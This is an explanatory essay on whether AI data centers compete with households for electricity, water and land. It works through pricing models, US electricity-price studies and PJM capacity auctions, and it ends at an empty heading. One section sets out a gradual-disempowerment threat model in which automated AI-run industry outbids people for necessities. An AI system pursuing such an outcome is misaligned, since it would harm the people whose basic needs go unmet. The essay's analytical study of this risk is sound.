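# Competition for physical resources between AI-driven production and human needs

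## How machines and people come to compete for the same resources

Companies train and run AI models in data centers, which are buildings that hold thousands of servers. Data centers take up land and need electricity, and many designs also need water for cooling. Many of the power plants that supply them burn fuel and release waste gases into the air. People depend on the same electricity, water, land and air to stay warm, grow food and remain healthy.

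Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that, without any AI revolt, AI systems might outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. Economists who study power systems often point to a more hopeful record. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) note in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that US electricity demand rose through the second half of the 20th century while real prices fell. These economists and the researchers worried about AI mostly consider different time spans, and some of their disagreement disappears once the terms are clear.

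### Terms

AI-driven production means data centers and the power plants, factories and robots that AI systems run or that companies build to serve AI systems. Data centers and their power supply make up nearly all of it today. The factories and robots matter for the long-run scenarios.

A resource is rival if using it leaves less for others. A kilowatt-hour that runs a server cannot also run a refrigerator. Software is not rival, because giving one person a copy takes nothing from anyone else. An economy could therefore make digital goods almost free while the things that keep people alive grew scarce. Kulveit and colleagues describe such a future, with plentiful virtual entertainment and unaffordable basics.

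How scarce a rival resource becomes depends on its supply response, which is how much more of it producers supply when its price rises, and how soon. Producers can supply more electricity, though this can take years. Land is a fixed resource, meaning that investment cannot increase its total amount, although it can raise yields per hectare.

People can lose a rival resource because its price rises, its quality falls, or an authority assigns it to someone else. A buyer outbids other users by paying a price they cannot or will not match. A factory owner who shuts down for an afternoon and sells the power chooses to do so for profit, while a pensioner who turns off the heating has little choice, but both appear in market data as the same drop in demand.

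A resource's quality falls through depletion, which means using up or spoiling the resource, whether or not anyone pays for it. Exhaust from a gas turbine worsens the air for everyone downwind, and nobody offers to compensate them. Heavy pumping can make a well salty or dry. A higher income protects people from high prices, but it protects them less from bad air, and helps mainly those who can move away.

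An authority can allocate a resource without changing its price. If a utility has room for one more large connection and grants it to a data center, a housing developer has to wait even though the tariff hasn't changed. A regulator can also use this power to favor residents, for example by reserving water for homes instead of assigning it to a data center.

### A town with 100 units of power

A hypothetical town illustrates the role of supply. It has 100 units of power. Its households demand 120 − 2P units at a price of P per unit, so they use all 100 units when the price is 10. A company then opens a data center that needs 40 units and will pay up to 50 for each.

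Suppose first that supply cannot grow beyond 100 units. Households and the data center together demand 160 − 2P units, which equals 100 at a price of 30. That price is still below the company's ceiling, so the company buys all 40 units it wants and households get the remaining 60.

Now suppose producers supply 80 + 2P units. They still supply 100 at the old price of 10, but more as the price rises. Demand equals supply when 160 − 2P = 80 + 2P, which gives a price of 20.

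| Case | Price | Total supply | Data center | Households | Household spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Data center, fixed supply | 30 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 1,800 |
| Data center, supply of 80 + 2P | 20 | 120 | 40 | 80 | 1,600 |

Households pay more in total and get less power in both cases, but the supply response halves their loss. The formula combines all households, so it doesn't show which ones cut back. A fall from 100 units to 60 could mean that every home uses somewhat less, or that richer homes use as much as before and poorer ones lose power entirely.

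Because supply is fixed, the 40 units have to come out of household use whatever the price. The less readily households cut back, the more the price must rise. In the town, a 10 percent rise from the starting price lowers household use by 2 percent. Watten and colleagues cite a central estimate of about half that for real electricity customers in the short run. If the town's households responded that weakly (a demand of 110 − P), the price would have to reach 50, the most the company will pay, before they gave up 40 units.

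The size of the new demand matters at least as much. Suppose the company would buy any amount of power at 50 per unit. The price then rises to 50 under either supply rule, and households keep 20 units. Producers who can expand deliver 180 units instead of 100, but all of the extra power goes to the data center. A supply response protects households well if the new buyer's need is limited, but if that need is unlimited, it protects them only when producers can keep adding units at a cost well below what the buyer will pay. People who worry about next year's bills usually have a limited buyer in mind, while those who worry about the far future are thinking of an unlimited one.

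Watten and colleagues explain that US retail electricity rates, unlike prices in the town, are based at least partly on the average cost of the whole system, including existing plants and wires. While the equipment stays fixed, extra demand makes grid operators switch on more expensive generators, which pushes wholesale prices up. The same demand spreads the fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours, which pulls the average down. If the demand lasts and companies can build, new plants may cost less per unit than the old ones, and the average price can fall. The town has no fixed costs to spread, so the effect of scarcity is clearer there than in an electricity bill.

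### How much electricity data centers use

In 2024 data centers used about 4.5 percent of US electricity, more than double their consumption five years earlier. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the power industry, estimates in *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) that they used 177 to 192 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024. It projects that they will use roughly 380 to 790 TWh in 2030, or 9 to 17 percent of the national total.

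The range is wide because nobody knows how many planned data centers developers will finish. EPRI's low scenario counts most of the projects now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. Its high scenario counts every project in both groups, plus 30 percent of those in early planning. A surge of new projects led EPRI to raise its projections by about 60 percent over its 2024 estimates. But EPRI warns that new sites fill up over several years and that their peak demand typically stays well below the stated maximum, so announcements are an unreliable guide to demand.

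Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research center, has a similar estimate. It expects data centers to use 9.5 to 15 percent of US electricity by the end of the decade, with a central estimate of about 11.8 percent (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). It also expects them to account for more than 40 percent of the growth in US electricity demand over the next five years.

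These totals cover all data centers. EPRI attributes 15 to 25 percent of their electricity use to AI, or roughly 1 percent of US electricity consumption. Streaming and other data-heavy services use most of the rest. AI's share is rising quickly.

The proportions are smaller worldwide. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, put data-center consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and projected 950 TWh for 2030, around 3 percent of world demand. Its newest outlook, from November 2026, projects roughly 1,000 TWh by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That projection uses the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which follows policies that governments have adopted or put forward. The projection has changed little since 2025, when the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*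 gave 945 TWh and described a 3 percent share as limited.

The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* puts world electricity consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so data centers used about 1.7 percent of it. Their consumption grew by 17 percent, compared with 3 percent for electricity as a whole, but they accounted for only about 70 TWh of the more than 800 TWh added. Industry, appliances, cooling and electric vehicles also increased demand.

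Data centers' share of electricity use on a single grid can be very different from the world average. They consume more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and EPRI projects that this share will reach 41 to 59 percent by 2030. Up to seven more states, including Arizona, Iowa and Oregon, could pass 20 percent by then. A household in northern Virginia is much closer to the invented town's situation than the global 1.7 percent suggests.

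### Six premises

The argument that this competition could end badly for people has six premises:

1. AI-driven production and people need the same limited things.
2. The supply of those things will not grow fast enough for both.
3. The machines' operators will be able to outpay people.
4. Industry will keep growing when it no longer serves people.
5. Industry will use up unpriced resources without any bidding.
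6. Public rules will not protect the human share.

Few people dispute that data centers and people need some of the same resources. *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (Korecki and Carissimo, 2026), a philosophical essay, likens the data center to an organism that competes with plants for space, water and sunlight, and with animals and humans for water and energy. Data centers compete with farmers for land, water and energy, but they don't consume the crops.

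The claim that supply is slow rests partly on construction schedules. EPRI notes that developers can bring a data center online in a few years, while power plants, transmission lines and substations often take many years to plan and build. Orders for gas turbines jumped 70 percent in 2025 and exposed bottlenecks in manufacturing them. But shortages hold back data centers too. The IEA judges that bottlenecks in energy equipment and chips have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. In the town, the shortage that keeps producers at 100 units might also delay the data center.

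The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend 75 percent more in 2026. Five companies now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production. No group of households could match such sums when bidding for a scarce turbine or building site. But the companies can no longer fund the buildout from their own balance sheets, and the investors who make up the difference want a return. If those investors lost confidence, the companies would bid less.

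This need for revenue also makes today's industry depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and a company that pays high electricity prices has to recover the cost from customers, most of whom ultimately depend on someone's wage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence would end if AI replaced human labor, because money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and markets might shift from resource-intensive human goods to more profitable AI-focused activities. The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls the extreme form of such an economy the production web, a network of automated companies that trade with each other and need no human workers or customers. Current electricity figures cannot test this premise, since they all come from an economy that still has human customers.

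Producers can deplete a shared resource without outbidding anyone for it. Where no carbon price applies, for example, the owner of a gas-fired plant can release carbon dioxide without paying to do so. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA expects data-center emissions to grow by that percentage by the end of the decade. These emissions start from a small share of the world total, so the percentage is better evidence that the pressure is growing than of how large it is.

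Kulveit and colleagues doubt that government regulation would protect people's access to resources. AI may advance faster than regulators can adapt, and a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. So far, American politics has pushed back. Watten and colleagues report that numerous cities and towns have enacted moratoriums on data centers or resisted projects, legislators have introduced bans in several states, and seven major technology companies signed a White House pledge on electricity costs in March 2026. But these events involve a public that still works, pays taxes and votes, so they offer little guidance on the pessimistic case, in which the state no longer needs people's work or taxes.

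### A mild form and an extreme form

The mild form of the argument predicts that necessities will cost more in some places. Machines and people needing the same resources, a few years in which supply is slow to grow, and one well-funded buyer are enough to cause this. People pay more for power or drill deeper wells, and poorer households give up things they would rather keep.

The extreme form of the argument is that people cannot survive. For machines to outbid people on that scale, almost every premise would have to hold widely and for a long time: supply falls behind permanently, people's incomes never catch up, industry grows without them, and no government reserves a share of resources for them. Depletion could lead to the same outcome more directly, since spoiled air or water can harm even people with plenty of money.

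The extreme form matches what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, in which people "struggle to meet even basic needs despite living in an ostensibly wealthy economy". Their less extreme scenario, relative disempowerment, differs from the mild form. In relative disempowerment, people keep significant wealth and may even grow richer, while their share of economic influence shrinks. In the town, households would still use their 100 units at the old price, while a data center used 10,000.

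Evidence for or against the mild form comes from utility bills, well levels and the auction prices of grid operators such as PJM, the largest in the United States, but the cause of a change is hard to isolate. California's average electricity prices rose by nearly 40 percent between 2021 and 2024, but Watten and colleagues attribute this largely to the cost of wildfires, and data centers there grew little relative to demand. A rising bill in a state with many data centers therefore does not by itself prove that they caused the increase.

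Bills cannot settle the extreme form, because it concerns decades that have not happened yet. The evidence has to come from economic theory (who would own the scarce things, what human work would still earn) and from physics (how much energy the Earth can supply and how much waste heat it can shed). Data centers' present share of world electricity, 1.7 percent, is a poor guide in either direction. The IEA projects that their use will roughly double in five years, and six such doublings in a row would carry it past today's total world consumption in about thirty. Growth on that scale would require an enormous number of new power plants, as well as buyers, human or automated, who kept paying for more computing the whole time.

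## Electricity prices when power supply can grow

In the town with 100 units of power, households were worse off under both supply rules. But real electricity rates also have to cover fixed costs, so a large new customer can lower rates for everyone by paying part of those costs.

In much of the United States, households buy power from a local monopoly. Regulators set its rates to cover its reasonable costs plus a return on its investments, a system that Lesser and McCormick (2026) call cost-of-service regulation. Much of this revenue pays for plants, poles and wires, which cost the same whether or not sales rise. Watten and colleagues cite a wholesale price of about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in the Northeast from 2014 to 2016. Retail customers there paid more than 10 cents, and the national average retail price was 12 cents.

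### When a new customer lowers the average price

Suppose a utility sells Q kWh a year at an average price of p, and a new customer buys another q kWh a year, adding c per kWh to the utility's costs. The new average price is (pQ + cq) / (Q + q), which is lower than p whenever c is lower than p. But c has to include every cost that the customer causes, even those that show up elsewhere in the utility's accounts.

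A hypothetical utility sells 1 billion kWh a year. Its plants and wires cost $80 million a year, and fuel and purchased power cost 4 cents per kWh, or $40 million. The average price is therefore 12 cents per kWh. A data center operator then asks for another 200 million kWh a year.

| Case | Added cost | Added cost per new kWh | New average price | Yearly bill for a home using 10,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
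| Before the data center | – | – | 12.0 cents | $1,200 |
| The grid has spare capacity | $8 million | 4 cents | 10.7 cents | $1,067 |
| The utility builds at normal cost | $16 million | 8 cents | 11.3 cents | $1,133 |
| The utility builds at inflated cost | $28 million | 14 cents | 12.3 cents | $1,233 |
| Nobody builds, and all power rises from 4 to 6 cents | $32 million | 16 cents | 12.7 cents | $1,267 |

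In the last case, the data center's own power costs only 6 cents per kWh, half the average retail price, but everyone's bill goes up because the added demand raises the price of the billion kWh that the utility was already buying by 2 cents each. Watten and colleagues acknowledge this effect for restructured markets, where utilities buy power at a market price instead of producing it themselves. A large jump in demand there raises the cost of all power that long-term contracts don't cover.

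Their own calculation suggests that the condition for falling prices has held almost everywhere in the country. On a grid with spare capacity, the added cost is mostly fuel. If this added cost is half the average price, 10 percent more demand lowers the average by about 5 percent. Without spare capacity, the utility also has to pay for a new plant. A gas plant normally has fixed costs of about 2 cents per kWh, and the recent turbine shortage has raised capital costs by about 60 percent. Even with a 15 percent safety reserve, the new plant then adds less than 4 cents to the 4 cents of running cost, for a total below 8 cents per kWh.

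By the same arithmetic, the total would pass 12 cents only if plant costs rose to about three and a half times their old level. That margin is wide, but the calculation leaves out the cost of new wires and any rise in the price of existing power, and it applies only to small additions of demand.

### The highway study

Watten and colleagues studied how data centers affected actual prices by combining the revenue and sales of electricity providers in 48 states from 2015 to 2024 with records of when data centers opened or expanded. Developers added 21.3 gigawatts of data center capacity in those years, not counting cryptocurrency facilities.

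Simply comparing states could mislead, because developers choose where to build. Data centers will seem to hold prices down if developers look for places where power will stay cheap, and to push prices up if developers prefer utilities that can connect them quickly and those utilities have spent heavily on equipment.

Economists deal with this problem by looking for an instrument, something that affects where data centers go but has no other link to electricity prices. Watten and colleagues chose the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which usually follow the interstates, but the planners of 1947 could not have known about electricity prices in 2020. The researchers used each state's planned highway length to predict its data-center capacity, allowing for population, economic output and region, and then checked whether residential prices were lower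 in states with more predicted capacity.

Watten and colleagues' main estimate is that 10 percent more data-center capacity lowers residential electricity prices by about 0.4 percent. They calculate that between 2019 and 2024 the average residential customer lived in a state where data-center capacity grew by 160 percent, and that this growth cut the customer's rates by 6 percent.

The study measures growth on a nearly logarithmic scale, so the 160 percent increase (1.6 on that scale) means that capacity grew about fivefold. For the same reason, the 3.5 percent price cut that Watten and colleagues report for a doubling of capacity corresponds to growth by a factor of 2.7. An actual doubling would lower prices by about 2.4 percent.

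The highway plan is also a fairly weak predictor of where data centers are. Economists measure an instrument's strength with the F statistic and usually want it to be at least 10, but here it is 7.8. Watten and colleagues therefore report a confidence interval that allows for weak instruments. It runs from a 1.4 percent fall to a 12.1 percent fall per doubling on their scale, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

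But the interval does not account for other ways highways might affect electricity prices. The method would attribute those effects to data centers, and a weak instrument would magnify the error. For instance, interstates also attract warehouses and factories, whose electricity use spreads fixed costs just as a data center's does. The study cannot control for commercial and industrial electricity sales, because these include sales to data centers. In one check, it controls for new wind, solar, gas and storage plants and finds similar results.

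Another limitation is that the 1947 plan never changes, so the researchers can't use it to compare a state with its own past and instead compare states within 16 regions. California, Texas, Florida and New York, the four most populous states, are each their own region, so they contribute almost nothing to the comparison. Virginia, which leads the country in data centers, is compared only with the Carolinas.

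When Watten and colleagues follow each state over time instead of using highways as an instrument, the estimated effect shrinks to less than a tenth of its size. Year-to-year changes show no effect. The researchers suggest that the savings take years to appear. States with long highways may also differ from their neighbors in some way that the controls miss. Restricting the data to 2019–2024 makes the instrument much stronger (F = 21.6) but halves the estimated saving, from 6 percent to roughly 3 percent.

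Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, which serves an industry that profits from selling more electricity. That is a reason to seek independent confirmation, though the price data are public, so other researchers can check them. The more serious problem is that the study ends in 2024, before shortages in PJM began to raise household bills.

Watten and colleagues warn that supply constraints could reverse their result. Gas turbines and transformers are scarce, tariffs have made solar panels more expensive, and the federal government has stalled approvals for wind and solar projects. Households could also lose if developers cancel data centers after a utility has built for them, because the utility would have more fixed costs and no new sales to spread them over.

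The study also leaves out nationwide effects, such as a higher price for natural gas. Generating electricity for data centers took about 2 percent of the gas used in the US in 2024. Watten and colleagues expected little effect on the gas price because exports had linked American gas to a much larger world market. They add in a footnote that the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz has broken this link, since US export terminals are at capacity.

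### Studies that find no savings, or higher prices

Other research supports the idea that growth can lower prices. Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, compared price changes in 48 states between 2019 and 2024. They allowed for rooftop solar, renewable energy mandates, gas prices and several other factors. Where electricity sales grew by an extra 10 percent, the average price ended up about 0.6 cents per kWh lower after inflation.

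This is a correlation, and it covers all growth in demand, not just growth from data centers. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since high prices encourage customers to use less or install solar panels. Wiser and colleagues consider this a minor problem over five years because customers respond little to price. Watten and colleagues are less confident and think selection bias is likely.

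Studies of data centers themselves are less favorable. *Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covers almost the same years as the highway study and finds that data centers raised household rates. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) finds price increases in an earlier period. Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California also find increases in more recent data, according to a summary in the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Rising Electricity Rates*. *Is AI Trained on Public Money?* (Garcia-Appendini, Mihet and Feher, 2025) detects no effect on local prices.

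| Study | Comparison | Years | Effect on electricity prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | States, by data-center capacity | 2015–2024 | Residential: down 0.4% for 10% more capacity |
| Wiser and colleagues | States, by growth in all electricity sales | 2019–2024 | All customers: down 0.6 cents for 10% more sales |
| Meeks and colleagues | Utilities, by data-center entry | 2010–2024 | All customers: up 2.7%; residential: up 2.1% |
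| Garcia-Appendini and colleagues | Local areas, by data-center energy use | 2010–2023 | None detected |
| Alvarez and colleagues | Counties, by data-center revenue | 1995–2020 | All customers: up, but no clear effect within states |
| Ryu and Hiatt, in NCEA | Utilities, by data-center capacity | 2015–2025 | Residential: up 0.62% for a doubling of capacity |

Meeks and colleagues contradict Watten and colleagues most directly, but their results fit the fixed-cost mechanism. They find that utilities invest more after a data center arrives and that prices rise less where the grid is used more fully. The two groups disagree about how large the new costs have been compared with the savings.

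Differences between states explain some of the conflict. Alvarez and colleagues also use distance to fiber-optic lines as an instrument, but they get the opposite sign. When they compare only counties in the same state, their estimate falls to a ninth of its original size and is no longer distinguishable from zero. This is a hard test to pass, because counties with the same utility have the same recorded price. Still, the savings that Watten and colleagues estimate also nearly vanish when they compare each state with itself. The larger estimates in both studies depend on comparing states, which differ in many ways that are hard to measure.

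The timing is also unclear. Watten and colleagues propose that savings come late, while Alvarez and colleagues find that price increases come late. Researchers disagree about which customers are affected, too. Meeks and colleagues find the increases mainly at investor-owned utilities, where rates rise by 5.6 percent on average. Ryu and Hiatt find no significant effect at those utilities but find increases at cooperatives and city-owned utilities, which may be less able to protect themselves from swings in wholesale prices.

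A household with a monthly bill of $150 would save $9 with a 6 percent fall and pay about $3 more with a 2.1 percent rise. The evidence up to 2024 doesn't settle which is closer to the truth, but it gives little support to the idea that data centers caused a general surge in bills. There was no such surge. Wiser, Barbose and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, calculate that the average price in 2025 was only 3 percent above its 2019 level after inflation.

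### How a utility can keep the savings from households

A lower average price doesn't guarantee a lower price for households. In the earlier case where the utility builds at normal cost, the data center adds $16 million to the utility's expenses, and the new average price across all customers is 11.3 cents whatever rate the data center pays. If the data center pays that average, it contributes about $23 million, and the surplus lowers everyone else's rates. If it negotiates a price of 8 cents, it just covers the expenses it adds, and the other customers still pay 12 cents. At 6 cents, it falls $4 million short, and the others pay 12.4 cents.

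Researchers disagree about whether growth in electricity use has benefited households as much as businesses. Wiser and colleagues find that the link between growth and lower prices is smaller for residential customers, and not statistically significant. They write that the division of costs has tended to favor large commercial customers. Watten and colleagues instead find larger savings for households than for businesses. A 10 percent rise in a state's commercial and industrial electricity sales is associated with households paying about 1 percent less per unit of electricity. They see this as evidence against a widespread subsidy from households to business.

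Both groups use state totals, which do not show what a particular data center pays. Watten and colleagues also exclude companies that sell only energy or only its delivery, as some do in states with retail competition. These companies account for 7 percent of residential sales, so excluding them probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The exclusion is still unfortunate, because Meeks and colleagues find larger price increases in restructured markets.

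A utility can also keep the savings, at least for a while. Regulators usually revise rates in a formal proceeding called a rate case, and years can pass between rate cases. If a data center starts paying in the meantime, the utility keeps the extra revenue unless the regulator has arranged to return it to customers.

In its next rate case, the utility can propose new investments instead of lower rates. Its profit depends on how much capital it has invested, an incentive that American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* (2026) sums up as "spend more, make more". In the example with spare capacity, keeping the price at 12 cents would bring in $16 million a year more than the utility's costs. If each dollar of new equipment adds 10 cents to its yearly allowed costs, $160 million of equipment would raise those costs by the full $16 million. Households would see an unchanged rate and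 would not learn that it could have fallen.

Some of this spending is necessary. At Brookings' March 2026 panel *Why are electricity prices rising in the US*, Brendan Pierpont of the think tank Energy Innovation said that about a third of investment in local distribution replaces aging equipment and another third makes the grid more resistant to storms and other hazards. Regulators have to judge which projects are worth the money. Investor-owned utilities asked for $31 billion in rate increases in 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates*. In the same article, Robin Millican, co-author of a Columbia University review of the research, warns that lower prices are "not automatic" and depend on supply, how costs are divided and how rates are designed.

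### How long supply can keep up

Up to 2024, electricity supply in the United States as a whole grew fast enough for both machines and people, contrary to what the pessimistic argument assumes. But supply did not have to grow quickly, because demand rose by only about 1.5 percent a year from 2021 to 2024, according to Watten and colleagues.

Much of the easy growth may be over. Pierpont estimated that transmission and distribution equipment runs at perhaps 40 percent of its capacity on average, so it could carry far more energy outside peak hours. But he also said that data-center developers have already searched the country for places with room to connect, and that almost none are left. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, says the condition for falling prices no longer holds there because new capacity costs more than the average. In *Data-center growth impacts household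 electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026), Zhou, Xia and colleagues project that planned data centers in Texas will add 1.64 cents per kWh to household costs in one representative case, or 0.92 cents if companies can build gas plants nearby.

Even where companies can build freely, spreading fixed costs over more sales can lower the average price only toward the cost of adding supply. Suppose the utility in the example can always add supply at 8 cents per kWh. If data centers raised its total sales tenfold, the average price would fall from 12 cents to 8.4. Further growth would bring it closer to 8 but never below. From then on, household bills would depend almost entirely on the cost of the next power plant.

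## Electricity prices when power supply cannot grow in time

Household bills can settle near the cost of the next power plant only if that plant comes online before the new demand arrives. In the PJM region, which stretches from Illinois to Virginia and has about 67 million residents, new demand is arriving before the plants needed to meet it are finished. The price PJM pays to have enough power plants on hand has risen elevenfold in four auctions, and a price cap kept it from rising further.

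### How the auction sets a price

A plant that runs only on the hottest and coldest days may not sell enough electricity to stay open. PJM therefore runs a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand. At a price of $325 per megawatt (MW) per day, the owner of a plant that counts for 500 MW receives about $59 million a year, on top of earnings from selling electricity.

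*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, describes how PJM's capacity auction works. PJM forecasts peak demand for a year that starts in June. It adds a reserve, 20 percent in the latest auction, large enough that it expects to cut customers off only about once in ten years. Then it estimates how much each type of plant would contribute in an emergency, since machines break down and fuel runs short. An eight-hour battery, for example, counts for 70 percent of its rated power. Owners state the lowest price they will accept, and PJM takes the cheapest offers first and pays every owner it accepts the same price.

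That price depends on how supply compares with PJM's target. Most customers pay fixed rates and don't react to wholesale prices, so PJM sets a demand curve on their behalf. It pays the maximum price if supply is 99 percent of the target or less, half the maximum at 101.5 percent, and nothing at 106 percent.

A hypothetical grid has 103,000 MW of plants, no way to add more, and a maximum price of $500. The plant owners will accept any price.

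| PJM's target | Supply as a share of the target | Price per megawatt-day | Yearly payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97,000 MW | 106.2% | $0 | $0 |
| 100,000 MW | 103.0% | $167 | $6.3 billion |
| 103,000 MW | 100.0% | $400 | $15.0 billion |
| 106,000 MW | 97.2% | $500 | $18.8 billion |

When the target rises from 100,000 to 103,000 MW, customers pay 140 percent more for the same plants. The extra money is scarcity rent, income beyond the cost of supply that owners receive because a resource is limited. When the target reaches 106,000 MW, the price hits its maximum and the grid is 3,000 MW short.

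### Why so few new plants arrive

PJM designed the auction to take place three years before customers need the plants. Delays cut the lead time to about 18 months for the December 2025 auction and 23 months for the July 2026 one, which is too short for most large projects. A new plant also has to wait while PJM studies its effect on the grid, and PJM still has a backlog of requests.

Faster studies would not be enough. PJM (2025) counted more than 46,000 MW of projects that it had approved but developers had not built. Lahvis and colleagues blame permits, disputes over sites and shortages of equipment. They cite cost estimates of up to $3,000 per kilowatt for a new gas plant, compared with $1,100 in a 2022 estimate.

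If capital costs 10 percent a year, the older figure works out to about $300 per megawatt-day and the newer one to about $820. A capacity price of $325 alone would have covered the first. Today's developer has to earn the rest of the $820 by selling electricity, and the auction guarantees the capacity price for only one year. The developer also risks that the forecast data centers will not be built, or that PJM will change its rules before the plant opens.

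Supply had responded little by the July 2026 auction. PJM's forecast of peak demand rose by about 1,400 MW, largely because of big new customers, while new plants and upgrades added 525 MW, down from 774 MW in the previous auction. The total capacity that PJM accepted grew by 3,700 MW, but PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) attributes this mainly to crediting plants with more capacity and to owners holding back fewer plants.

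PJM also simulated the July auction without the price cap. The price would have been about $555 in most of the region, 71 percent above the actual price, but it would have secured only 77 MW more, an increase of less than 0.1 percent. Almost no other capacity was available for 2028/29. The simulation reuses the offers that owners made under the cap, so it can't show how many plants a lasting high price would attract in the 2030s.

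### From $28.92 to the cap

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | PJM's simulated price without the cap | Total payments | Reserve secured | Reserve target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | – | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
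| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The later rise looks larger because it started from an unusually low price of $28.92 per megawatt-day in 2024/25. From 2018/19 to 2021/22, the price ranged from $77 to $165. Lahvis and colleagues cite the market monitor's estimates that keeping an existing gas plant open costs about $130 to $150 per megawatt-day. Plants also earn money from selling electricity, but at $28.92 some owners still had reason to close them. The price would probably have recovered somewhat even without data centers.

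PJM agreed to a price floor of roughly $175 and a cap of roughly $325 because Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, threatened to take the state out of PJM. According to PJM (2026), these limits cover four auctions, of which July's was the third. PJM has scheduled the fourth for December 2026. In the simulation without limits, total payments for 2028/29 come to $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than the actual total.

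A price cap lowers what customers pay but does not add the missing capacity. PJM's last two capacity auctions fell about 6,500 and 6,800 MW short of its target, the first region-wide shortfalls in its history. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the first of these to surging data-center demand and slow global supply chains.

PJM still plans to have 14.7 percent more capacity than the forecast peak, instead of 20 percent, so it does not expect to switch off 6,800 MW of customers. The smaller reserve does make outages more likely during a heat wave or a run of breakdowns. PJM also warns that a price cap can discourage investment, in which case customers save money now but face a longer shortage.

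The totals in the table overstate what customers pay, because some utilities avoid the auction price by owning plants or holding long-term contracts. New Jersey's customers have little of this protection. Lahvis and colleagues report that average electricity bills there rose by 17 to 20 percent in 2025, partly because of the auction. Greene and Willey (2026), in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem*, blame PJM's growing dependence on spot prices instead of competition itself. Long-term contracts would have protected more customers from the jump, but would not have sped up turbine deliveries.

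### The auction rerun without data centers

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much data centers add to the total cost of each auction by rerunning it without their demand and subtracting the result from the actual total.

For 2025/26 the difference was $9.33 billion (also cited by S&P Global, 2026), or 63 percent of the $14.7 billion total. Without data centers, customers would still have paid about $5.4 billion, more than twice the previous year's bill. Lahvis and colleagues report that data-center demand raised payments in that auction by 174 percent but the amount of capacity by only 1.7 percent. For 2026/27, the increases were 82 percent and 0.7 percent.

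The monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the July 2026 total to data centers (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Over four auctions, they account for $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46 percent. The yearly amount has fallen since 2025/26, but mostly because the cap hides part of the effect. Lahvis and colleagues note that without the cap, data centers would have raised payments for 2027/28 by 283 percent instead of 66 percent.

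Most of this money is for supplying data centers that did not exist when PJM held the auctions. Utility Dive reports that planned facilities accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the 2027/28 auction. If developers cancel or delay those projects, customers will have paid scarcity prices for a shortage that did not occur. PJM has since tightened its forecasts and now counts a large new customer as firm demand only if the customer has committed money and has, for example, an agreement for electric service.

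The rerun changes demand, but its result also depends on supply. If it keeps the offers that owners actually made, as PJM's simulation without the cap does, it assumes that the same plants would exist without data centers. That is reasonable for one auction, since owners cannot build or replace a large plant in two years. Over a longer period, lower prices would have led some owners to close plants, and prices would have gradually risen again. The rerun therefore measures the cost of unexpected demand well, but it probably overstates how much cheaper power would be if the data-center boom had never happened.

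In the hypothetical grid, removing 3,000 MW of data centers would cut the price from $400 to $167, and building 3,000 MW of plants would cut it to about $170. Either data centers or slow construction can therefore be blamed for nearly the whole increase, so these figures can't be used to divide the blame between them.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, make a claim of the second kind. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and they estimate that errors in PJM's version cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy data, and the monitor and PJM see data-center growth as the main pressure. But the estimate is not absurd, because even a small error in the target is expensive where the demand curve is steep. It can't simply be added to or subtracted from the monitor's figure, since the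 two estimates partly overlap.

The cost to a household is noticeable but not enormous. A home that draws 2 kilowatts when the grid reaches its peak and pays the full auction price would have a yearly capacity cost of $21 in 2024/25, $197 in 2025/26 and $237 in 2028/29. By the monitor's percentages, data centers account for $124 of the 2025/26 cost and $91 of the 2028/29 cost, or roughly $10 and $8 a month.

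### Wholesale prices in early 2026

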